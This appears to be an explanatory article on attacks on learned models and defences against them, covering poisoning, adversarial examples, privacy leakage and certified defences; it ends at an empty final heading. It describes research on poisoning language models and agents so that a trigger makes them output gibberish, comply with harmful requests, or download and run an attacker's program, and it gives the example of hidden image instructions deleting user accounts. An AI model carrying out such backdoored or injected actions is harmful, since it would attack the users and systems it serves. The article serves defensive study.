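# Training machine-learning models to resist data poisoning, adversarial examples and privacy leakage

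## Three ways to attack a learned model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To build a spam filter, for example, engineers collect e-mails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and an algorithm adjusts the filter until its answers match the labels. Such models now screen mail, recognise faces, detect malware and, in the case of large language models, write text and code.

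Learning from data also exposes a model to attacks that conventional software doesn't face. An outsider can tamper with the training data (data poisoning), craft inputs that the finished model gets wrong (adversarial examples), or study the model's outputs to find out whose records it learned from (privacy leakage). Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues both for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of the defences change how the model learns.

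### How a model learns

A spam filter simple enough to calculate by hand might count two words in each e-mail, "prize" and "meeting". It multiplies each count by a number, called a weight or parameter, and adds the results to get a score. A standard formula, the logistic function, turns the score into a probability that the e-mail is spam. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives 95%. The filter blocks anything above 50%. A large neural network also uses weights, but it has billions of them, arranged in layers.

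A training example is an input and its right answer, called a label. Suppose both weights start at zero and the first example is a spam message that contains "prize" twice. The filter gives it a 50% probability of being spam. The loss measures how wrong that prediction is. Here it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so it equals −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight grows. For this filter it equals (probability − label) × word count, with a label of 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. That gives (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1 for "prize" and 0 for "meeting". A negative gradient means a larger weight would lower the loss, so the weight update raises the "prize" weight by a fraction of the gradient's size, say half, to 0.5. The same message now scores 1.0, a 73% probability of spam, and its loss drops to 0.31.

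In practice, engineers average the gradient over a batch of examples, often dozens or hundreds, before each update, and repeat this many thousands of times. Then they freeze the weights and test the model on unaltered examples kept out of training. The share it gets right is called clean accuracy.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK* that test accuracy is an average, and that it assumes the data in training, testing and use all come from the same source. A model can score close to 100% and still fail on inputs that almost never occur naturally. An attacker can supply those inputs, or corrupt the source before training starts.

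### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker acts before or during training and needs to tamper only with the data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that any classifier is exposed to this attack if its operators retrain it on material collected in use. For example, if a mail provider retrains its spam filter on incoming mail, anyone with an e-mail address could try to poison the training data.

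The attacker sends junk that contains "meeting" four times, and the recipients mark it as spam. The filter had given this message a score of −4, or a 1.8% probability of spam, so the loss is large and the gradient for "meeting" is (0.018 − 1) × 4, or about −3.9. An update on this message alone would move the weight from −1.0 to nearly +1.0. In a batch of 100, the message has a hundredth of that effect, so the attacker would need a poisoned message in each of about sixty batches to bring the weight to zero. In practice it would take more, because legitimate mail pushes the weight back down.

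The attacker here does general damage by making the filter block ordinary mail until its owner switches it off. Nelson and co-authors did much the same to a real type of spam filter in 2008, using spam full of words from legitimate e-mails. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) calculated how to make a poisoned example more damaging. They attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can, trained to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. They took an image of a 7, labelled it 1, and retrained the classifier. Then they computed which small change to the image's pixels would most increase the loss on 500 separate images, made that change, and repeated the process.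 The stem of the 7 gradually straightened. In the runs they show, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above what an unaltered mislabelled digit did. However, the training set held only 100 images, and the attacker knew all of them, which they concede is generally unrealistic.

Operators monitor a model's accuracy, so they notice when general poisoning makes it collapse. Targeted poisoning avoids this problem for the attacker by affecting only a few chosen inputs. Around 2016, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, attackers sent millions of e-mails to Gmail to try to shift its spam classifier so that it would let their later malicious mail through. Others submitted near-copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, which then misclassified that family. In a "clean-label" attack, someone else assigns the labels to the poisoned examples,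 so the attacker relies on the examples' content to cause harm.

A backdoor is misbehaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *BadNets* (Gu et al., 2017) introduced the method for images. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training pictures and changes their labels to a chosen class, and the trained model then assigns that class to any picture with the patch. For the spam filter, the trigger might be a meaningless string that marks a message as legitimate. The attacker has to poison the training data and then present the trigger after the model is released. The model still does well on clean test data, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. Researchers have planted a backdoor in language models with only 250 poisoned documents.

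### Altering the input

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration of a panda photograph that the classifier labels correctly and a second photograph that looks the same to people but is mislabeled. The attacker acts after training, changes only the input, and often chooses which wrong output the model gives.

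The small filter has this weakness as well. A message with "prize" twice scores 3.0 and goes to the spam folder. If the sender adds "meeting" four times, the score falls to −1.0, the spam probability falls to 27%, and the message reaches the inbox. When a model is too large to inspect, an attacker can find such changes using gradients, as training does. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023) explain in *Security and Privacy of AI* that training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to lower the loss, while the attack computes it with respect to the input and changes the input to raise the loss. This requires a copy of the weights. An attacker without one can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs for many queries, or build the example against a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target.

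Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, tested this on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel cut a small network's accuracy from over 98% to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits nearly unreadable, yet the network still classified half of them correctly, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. A second network with fewer units misclassified 20.3% of the altered images but made no errors on images with random noise stronger than those alterations.

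Researchers had already used simple versions of the attack in 2004 to beat spam filters, which were linear models like the two-word filter above. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) therefore objects to treating the problem as a flaw specific to deep networks.

For images, researchers usually limit the size of the change to a perturbation radius, r. This limit suits other kinds of data less well. A spam message must still advertise something and malware must still run, but neither has to look unchanged. Criminals also may not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a review of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. Reviewers found 100 adversarial samples among them, whose makers had simply cropped, masked or blurred the images.

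### Learning about the training data

Privacy attacks also happen after training, but they extract information about the training records rather than change the model's behaviour. The attacker queries the model and reads its answers, or examines its weights if they are available.

Membership inference, the basic case, means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It works because training lowers the loss on the training examples more than on other examples. Suppose a company trained a larger filter on its internal mail, and an outsider has a copy of a confidential memo. A standard attack compares the memo's loss with a fixed threshold, such as the average training loss. If that average is 0.05 and the memo's loss is 0.01, the outsider guesses that the memo was in the training set. The two-word filter would reveal little about its training data, since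 two weights can hardly memorise anything.

Homer and co-authors had shown the attack on genomic statistics. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to commercial machine-learning services. They trained "shadow" models on similar data, for which they knew which records had been used in training. They then used these models to train another model to tell from outputs alone whether a record had been in the training set. On records of retail purchases, their median accuracy was 94% against models trained by Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, where random guessing would score 50%. On hospital records it was above 70%. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

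Extraction goes further and gets the model to reproduce text or other records from its training data. A spam filter returns only a probability, so the danger lies mostly with generative models. (Model extraction, despite the name, is the theft of the model's own weights.)

Model inversion reconstructs typical training inputs. For instance, an attacker can use a face recogniser to compute the image that the model most confidently identifies as a given person. The seriousness of this attack is debatable. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro argue that the result resembles real training inputs only when all members of a class look alike, and that it then "simply shows that machine learning works as it should". Shokri and colleagues add that a model built on a true statistical pattern reveals something about everyone who fits the pattern, including people outside the training data. Both points are sound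 for broad classes such as the digit 7, but they are less persuasive when a class is one person and the typical input is a likeness of that person. Terminology also varies. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, separate inversion from the reconstruction of exact records, while Vassilev and colleagues classify both as reconstruction.

### Defences inside and outside the model

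A defender can change the training process or leave the model as it is and add safeguards around it. Changes to training include cleaning the data beforehand, training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and adding noise to the gradients so that no single record has much influence. The effect of these changes is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has it, including one that an attacker has downloaded.

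Filters, detectors and access limits cost less than training a model to resist attacks, and an operator can install or replace them in an afternoon without retraining the model. They also protect against some attacks that training does not. For example, adding noise to the gradients protects the training data but does not stop an attacker from copying the model through its answers, while a cap on queries at least slows the copying. Training also cannot protect against a supplier who has tampered with the training code.

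Added-on defences leave the model itself as vulnerable as before. A backdoor stays in the weights, and an input filter will stop the trigger only if somebody knows what to look for. Access limits do not protect the model once its weights are public. Even when the weights are private, returning only the label and hiding the probabilities does not rule out membership inference, since Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that need only the label. Recent methods for finding adversarial examples by query typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, few enough to fit under many caps. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten different detectors of adversarial inputs. Encrypting the data during training offers no guarantee about what the model's outputs reveal.

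Some defences are borderline cases because they change the model's weights after the original training. For example, an engineer who discovers a backdoor in a finished model can try to remove it by training the model further or by deleting parts of the network.

### Resistance to known attacks, and proof

Defences of any kind are usually tested by running known attacks against them and counting how often the attacks succeed. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still gets right under a specified attack. High robust accuracy shows that the model resisted the attacks tested, but a different attack may succeed. Tramèr and co-authors took 13 published defences against adversarial examples, designed an attack for each with full knowledge of how it worked, and circumvented all 13.

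A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. The two-word filter is simple enough to certify by hand. Suppose an attacker can add up to r = 2 words to the message that scores 3.0 but can't delete any. The most harmful word, "meeting", lowers the score by 1.0 each time, so the lowest possible score is 1.0 and the message stays in the spam folder whichever words are added. At r = 4 the lowest possible score is −1.0, so the prediction can't be certified because the attacker can change it.

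In a neural network, a change to the input passes through many layers, so no such one-line sum exists. Exact verification takes a very large amount of computation for large networks. Randomised smoothing is a widely used alternative that classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority answer. This makes it possible to prove robustness for some test inputs, but it lowers accuracy on clean data. Differential privacy provides a similar guarantee for privacy by bounding how much one unit of training data can change the probability of any training result. This limits the success of every membership inference attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

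Such proofs cover only the changes they specify. A spammer who changes "prize" to "pr1ze" deletes one word and adds another, so the message's score drops from 3.0 to 0 without violating the certificate. Likewise, a proof about small pixel differences does not cover the cropping and blurring that the phishing gangs used on their images.

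## Writing the policy the model must satisfy

A security policy states who the attacker is, what they can do, what outcome they must not be able to cause, and how often failure is tolerated. "The model should be secure" can't be tested because it leaves open who is attacking and what counts as damage. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning software, uses the example of an image-sharing site whose model removes depictions of violence. For such a model, an engineer could try to refute the claim "The model labels this image violent, and would still do so after any change to 5% of its pixels or fewer."

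### The five parts of a policy

A testable policy specifies the attacker's access, the attacker's budget, the forbidden outcome, the tolerated failure rate and the kind of evidence.

Papernot and colleagues rank attackers by access, meaning what an attacker can see and change. During training, the weakest attackers can only read the data, while stronger ones can insert examples, alter existing ones or tamper with the training code. After training, some can only send queries, while others have all the weights. A model's owner can estimate the likely attacker's access by listing everyone who supplies data, builds the system or uses it, and noting how far to trust each of them.

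The budget is a number, such as how many training examples the attacker can insert or how far they can change an input. The forbidden outcome may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. For the image-sharing site, classifying a violent picture as harmless is probably worse than classifying a harmless one as violent. The chapter also gives forbidden outcomes of other kinds, such as someone extracting violent pictures from the model's training data, or instructions hidden in an image getting a language model to delete user accounts.

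Almost any learned model gets some unaltered test images wrong, so the policy has to tolerate a failure rate above zero. Some security requirements "may not be realistic at all" for such unreliable components, according to the chapter.

The last part, evidence, determines whether a robustness figure is an upper or a lower bound. If a model resists the attacks in a test on 60% of images, its true robustness is at most 60%, whereas certificates for 60% of images mean it is at least 60%.

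### Policies on inputs and training examples

Write f for the trained classifier and x for an input. The policy against adversarial examples is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and the policy must say how to measure it. One common measure, written L∞, is the largest change to any single value in the input. Another, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. In a small colour image made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, changing every number by 0.03 gives an L∞ size of 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.7. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 on both measures, which is larger than the first change under L∞ but smaller under L2. For malware, the policy instead needs rules about which features of a program an attacker can change.

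For poisoning, write A for the training algorithm, D for the training set and A(D) for the model that results. The policy is

A(D′)(x) = A(D)(x) for every D′ that differs from D by at most m added or removed examples,

with the random choices in training held fixed. Changing a label uses up two of the m, since it amounts to removing one example and adding another. The owner usually has only the possibly poisoned set and has never seen the clean one. That doesn't matter, because the relation works in both directions: if the set at hand is within m examples of the clean set, the clean set is within m of it, and both give the same prediction. The definition also covers backdoors if x is the picture with the trigger on it. The poisoned examples then cannot change the label that the model would have given that picture anyway.

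### Differential privacy

To limit each record's influence on the model, differential privacy requires a training algorithm that adds random noise, so that the same data could produce many different models. Let D and D′ be training sets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible models. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair, in either order, and for every S.

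Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which the presence of one record can multiply the probability of a result. The limit is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 at ε = 2, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. Delta (δ) is an allowance on top of that factor, and it has to be very small. An algorithm that publishes each training record with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing satisfies the definition even with ε = 0, but with 50,000 records and δ = 0.001, it would publish fifty of them on average.

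The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker examines the finished model and answers yes or no to the question of whether a certain photograph was in the training set. Let S be all the models for which the attacker would answer yes. If the photograph was in the set, the probability of a yes is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability of a yes is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

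true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At ε = 2, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives identifies at most about 7.4% of the records used in training. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every training record except the one being tested.

The limit gives less protection against an attacker who can tolerate more false positives. At ε = 2 and 12% false positives, the definition allows a true-positive rate of about 88%. At ε = 8 and 1% false positives, the formula gives 2,981%, which rules nothing out. Even so, a positive result may be weak evidence of membership when members are rare. Ignoring δ, no result at ε = 2 can multiply the odds of membership by more than 7.4, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 rises to at most about 7 in 1,000.

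### Why watching the outputs is not enough

An owner could watch the model in use and stop it when it breaks the policy, as operating systems do for many policies. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it before a forbidden step. For example, to prevent a program from sending messages after it has read a file, a monitor records whether the program has read a file and, if so, blocks the next message. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce a policy only if each run can be judged without reference to other runs and every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

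A ban on leaking secrets fails this condition. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have printed if the secret had been different, and the monitor never sees that other run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a policy on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. They describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy. A program that always outputs the secret bit violates the policy, but each of its runs is also a possible run of the first program, so inspecting runs one at a time cannot tell the two programs apart.

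The policies for learned models have this form too. If a classifier labels a picture "dog", the output looks the same whether the picture is an ordinary dog or an altered cat, so a violation is a pair of outputs for two pictures within r of each other. For poisoning, the pair consists of two models trained on different data. Differential privacy compares probabilities, so even a pair of runs can't show a violation, and a tester would have to train many models with and without the record. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes robustness and information flow among the requirements that cannot be judged from individual executions. A single failure also doesn't violate a policy that tolerates a certain failure rate, because the rate is an average over all runs, like the mean response time of a web service, which is one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples.

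The theorem rules out only enforcement by monitors that see one run at a time, so it does not prove that the owner must enforce these policies in training. Schneider notes that it does not cover analysing a program before it runs or rewriting it. A certificate resembles the analysis, and training for robustness resembles the rewriting. He also notes that a monitor can enforce a stricter policy that implies the one the owner wants. For example, a filter that blocked every answer would satisfy all three definitions, but it would make the model useless.

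Clarkson and Schneider describe another approach. If any violation can be shown with at most k runs, a checker can run k copies of the system and treat the combination as a single run. For adversarial examples k is 2, but there are far too many pairs to try. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small image can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, it can take 17 values, and the image has about 10^3,780 variants. Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee without trying them all. It wraps around the model at prediction time, although the model usually needs training on noisy images for the majority vote to be accurate. A defence outside the weights can therefore enforce the input policy, provided it uses more than one output.

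The argument for training is stronger for poisoning and privacy, because those policies compare training sets. Differential privacy, for example, is a property of the procedure that produced the weights, not of the weights themselves. However, an owner who keeps the weights secret can add noise to each answer instead of to the training. This protects the records from people who only send queries, but the protection is lost if the weights leak.

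### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires security against all three kinds of attack for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. In the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, these systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. Providers must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use.

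The article discusses robustness mainly in connection with errors and faults, and puts attacks by outsiders under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of failure from natural ones, such as a change in the kind of data the model receives. Much of what researchers call robustness therefore falls under cybersecurity in the Act.

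Article 15 specifies some forbidden outcomes, but a provider that has to show an "appropriate" level must still write the rest of the five-part policy itself. The article sets no radius, number of poisoned examples or ε, though it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

Providers have more time for this because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

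The US taxonomy NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary. Its current edition, from March 2025, classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories help the owner write the first three parts of a policy. The taxonomy is meant to give other standards a common language, so the owner still has to choose the tolerated failure rate.

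### A policy for an image classifier

Schneider recommends writing a system's policy as a collection of simple policies, since a single large one is hard to understand. For example, the policy for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 could have one line per attack. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

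| Attack | Access | Budget | Forbidden outcome | Tolerated failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Knows the data and the training method; can add or remove training images | m = 5 images | A test image gets the wrong label | 50% of test images | Certificate |
| Adversarial examples | Has the weights; can alter the input | r = 8/255 for each colour value (L∞) | A test image gets the wrong label | 40% of test images | Adaptive attacks |
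| Membership inference | Has the weights | Unlimited computing | The attacker identifies a training image | 7.4% of training images at 1% false positives (ε = 2, δ = 0.00001) | Proof about the training algorithm |

The budgets should come from the application. Five images would make sense if, say, the owner collected pictures from volunteers and let each upload five. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so r = 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 steps, which people can barely see. The unit in the privacy line is one image, which would be too weak if the same person appeared in many images.

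The first two lines forbid wrong labels, but the formal definitions forbid only changed predictions. A classifier that labeled every image "frog" would satisfy all three definitions while getting 90% of the test images wrong, so the owner should set a minimum clean accuracy alongside the policy.

The table still leaves gaps. An attacker who pastes a small white sticker on a picture changes a few pixels by far more than r, so the second line doesn't apply. An owner worried about stickers has to add a line for them. Schneider describes the same problem with his rule about files and messages, which works only if its definition of "send" includes every way a program can send a message, including any hidden deep in the system.

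### Two policies that let attacks through

The rule "poisoning must not lower test accuracy by more than one percentage point" sets a numeric limit and is easy to test, but it permits a perfect backdoor, which need not change the predicted label of any unaltered test image. Even without a trigger, a drop of one percentage point means 100 more misclassified test images, and the attacker may be able to choose which ones. The poisoning line in the table allows many more failures, but the owner can use its certificates to identify which predictions are safe from five poisoned images. The owner can also compute a certificate for a new image when it arrives, including one with a trigger on it.

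A privacy rule might cap the accuracy of membership inference attacks at 55%, where random guessing would score 50%. Suppose a tester mixes equal numbers of training images and other images, and an attack correctly identifies 10% of the training images and labels every other image as not in the training set. Its accuracy is 10% on the training images and 100% on the others, which averages to 55%, so the model passes. But on the whole training set of 50,000 images, the same attack would identify 5,000 with no false positives. Under the privacy line in the table, an attacker who makes no false positives can expect to identify at most a fraction δ of the training images, which here is half an image.

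## Training on data that may be poisoned

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples, which the poisoning line of a policy sets as m, matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Research on language models used to express the attacker's budget as a percentage. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in their training data is more text than most outsiders could plant.

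### How many documents it takes

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models more clean text, with the largest getting over 20 times as much as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They scored the models by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

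The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the data the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on. An attacker able to poison 0.1% of that data could have inserted about 600 times as many tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which developers train a finished model on examples of the behaviour they want. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Adding more clean examples made little difference to the attack's success, so developers can't rely on that as a defence.

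Further training on clean data slowly weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured this on a different model, Pythia 6.9B, using a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The attack's success rate fell gradually over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tested only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about why the speed differed. They also chose both backdoors for being easy to measure during training, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for a subtler one.

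### From a web page to an agent's actions

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Most of the text for pretraining, the long first stage of training, comes from crawls of the public web, and developers discard much of the crawled text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would be kept if the attacker posted it as comments on web pages. They edited downloaded copies of the pages rather than the live sites.

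Of 181,857 pages in a recent crawl, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with these comments then passed the filters for format, language and quality. About 0.13% of pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) would therefore carry a planted comment into the training set. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Advertisements don't work as a route because text extraction drops their content.

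The comparison with the 250 documents is loose, however, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the kind of poison that makes a model produce gibberish, but it left about two-thirds of the claims meant to shift a model's opinions.

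Evidence is mixed on whether later training removes the effects of poisoning. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and poisoned only the pretraining text. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

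After three stages of clean training, the agent with 4 billion parameters issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The trigger was a type of file path that could occur in ordinary work. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the figure for the largest agent was 10.5%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests.

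Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text in this experiment, or about 100 million tokens, far more than in the 250-document study. But the largest agent still sometimes issued the command when poison made up 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens. It's unclear which trend large commercial models would follow, because neither Graf nor Hu and their colleagues tested a model with more than 4 billion parameters, and a mild preference between companies is a very different behaviour from a fixed command.

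### Unlearning what the model learned too fast

A developer who can't keep poisoned examples out of the data can try to detect them during training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) assumes that a model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, because the trigger is a simple pattern that always appears with the label the attacker chose.

Early in training, the method holds the loss of each example near a threshold, such as 0.5. When an example's loss falls below the threshold, the trainer reverses that example's update to push the loss back up. Clean examples stay around the threshold, while poisoned ones keep dropping below it. The trainer then isolates the small percentage of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, the model learns normally from the other examples while the trainer raises its loss on the isolated ones, to break the link between trigger and label.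 This unlearning has to be strong because the isolated set usually contains only part of the poison, and the model keeps learning from the rest.

Unlearning can overshoot, as the two-word spam filter shows. One poisoned message had moved the weight for "meeting" from −1.0 to nearly +1.0. To unlearn it, the trainer computes the same gradient as in training but steps in the opposite direction. The filter now fits the message well, so the gradient is small and the first step lowers the weight by only 0.04. The steps grow as the loss rises. The ninth takes the weight from about −0.25 to −1.7, past its original value, and the tenth takes it to −3.7. At that point a spammer can get a message that contains "prize" twice into the inbox by adding "meeting" once.

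The trainer therefore has to stop unlearning before the model gets much worse at its task. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which applies unlearning to models that summarise text, takes at most 50 steps, each a tenth of the size used in fine-tuning. Every ten steps it tests the model on 500 clean examples and restores the previous version if the score is below 95% of the original. With these precautions, the summaries' word overlap with reference summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.006.

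Anti-Backdoor Learning fails when the poison isn't easy to learn. For example, a clean-label attack that targets a single test image may use no trigger, so its poisoned examples may not reach a low loss early. The method also has to track each example's loss over time, which is hard in pretraining because a language model typically trains on most documents only once.

### Filtering by gradient

A developer can look for poison before training by examining the update that each example would cause. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this in *GradSentry*, a filter for fine-tuning data. They expect a clean example to adjust the model mainly in directions it already uses. A poisoned example has to preserve the normal task and also teach the model to respond to the trigger, so they expect its gradient to spread over more directions.

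For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient of the model's last layer, which is a large table of numbers. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits the table into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. The filter takes the 16 strongest patterns and divides each strength by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. Its score is the normalised entropy

−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16,

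which is 0 if one pattern has all the strength and 1 if all are equal. With four patterns instead of 16, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 0.12, while shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 0.92. When the scores of a dataset form two clusters, the filter sets its threshold in the gap between them and discards every example above it. When they don't, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B, a language model, with four question-answering datasets and four types of trigger. The filter removed every poisoned example, and attack success (the share of triggered inputs on which the model misbehaves) fell to 0% in all 16 combinations. On the hardest dataset, it also discarded about 270 clean examples along with 340 poisoned ones, judging by its scores. When that dataset contained no poison, the filter still discarded about 11% of the examples.

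Zhao and colleagues also attacked their own filter by padding the poisoned questions with ordinary sentences and keeping more of the correct answer, and it still caught all the poison. But every attack in the study taught the model to add an invitation to click on a malicious link. This is out of place in an answer to a trivia question, which probably makes it easier to detect in the last layer. Poisoned answers that look normal, such as a false claim about a company, would be a harder test. They also leave open whether the method works for pretraining.

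### Limiting each contribution

A trainer can also leave the suspicious examples in and limit the damage they do. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong et al., 2020) tests this approach. Before each update, the trainer computes a separate gradient for every example, scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit (clipping), averages the results and adds random noise. With suitably calibrated noise, this procedure also provides differential privacy.

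In the spam filter, the poisoned message had a gradient of about 3.9. If the trainer clips gradients at 1.0 and uses batches of 100, each poisoned message moves the weight by 0.005, so the attacker needs about 200 poisoned batches instead of about 60 to bring the weight to zero. But clipping also slows the filter's learning from unusual legitimate messages.

Hong and co-authors found that a low clipping limit, even without noise, significantly reduced the success of an attack that used a single poisoned example. Adding noise lowers accuracy. Some combinations of clipping and noise halved the attack's success but reduced accuracy by a tenth, for example from 90% to 81%, which is a large loss for a partial defence. Clipping limits the size of an example's contribution but not its direction, so an attacker can compensate by planting more examples.

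The problem is more serious when many parties train a model together, because an attacker can then send false updates directly. Hospitals using federated learning might each compute a gradient on their own patients' records and send it to a server, which averages the gradients to update a shared model. Suppose 19 honest hospitals send values near 1.0 for some weight and an attacker sends −50. The median is still close to 1.0, but the average is about −1.55, so one participant has reversed the update to that weight.

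Taking the median for each weight separately works poorly in large models, because an attacker can shift all the medians slightly. In a model with 2³⁰ weights, about a billion, a shift of 0.01 in each adds up to an L2 change of about 328. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, compare methods by the guarantee

‖output − μ‖ ≤ β × σ,

where μ is the average of the honest updates and σ is their spread in the direction in which they vary most. For medians, β can grow with the square root of the number of weights. For stronger methods it stays roughly constant. These methods find the direction in which all the updates vary most, discard those furthest out along it and repeat.

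The stronger methods used to be too slow for neural networks, and the fastest required the server to know in advance how much honest updates vary. Lee and colleagues' algorithm, RandEigen, estimates the direction with a quick randomised calculation and doesn't need that information. They report that it neutralised ten attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. The proof assumes that attackers control fewer than one in twelve updates, although the method still worked in experiments where they controlled one in five. A trainer who holds all the data can also use it, by treating the gradients of individual examples as the updates.

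The guarantee applies to each training step separately. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might stay within the bound at every step and still reach its goal by the end of training.

### Practising on simulated attacks

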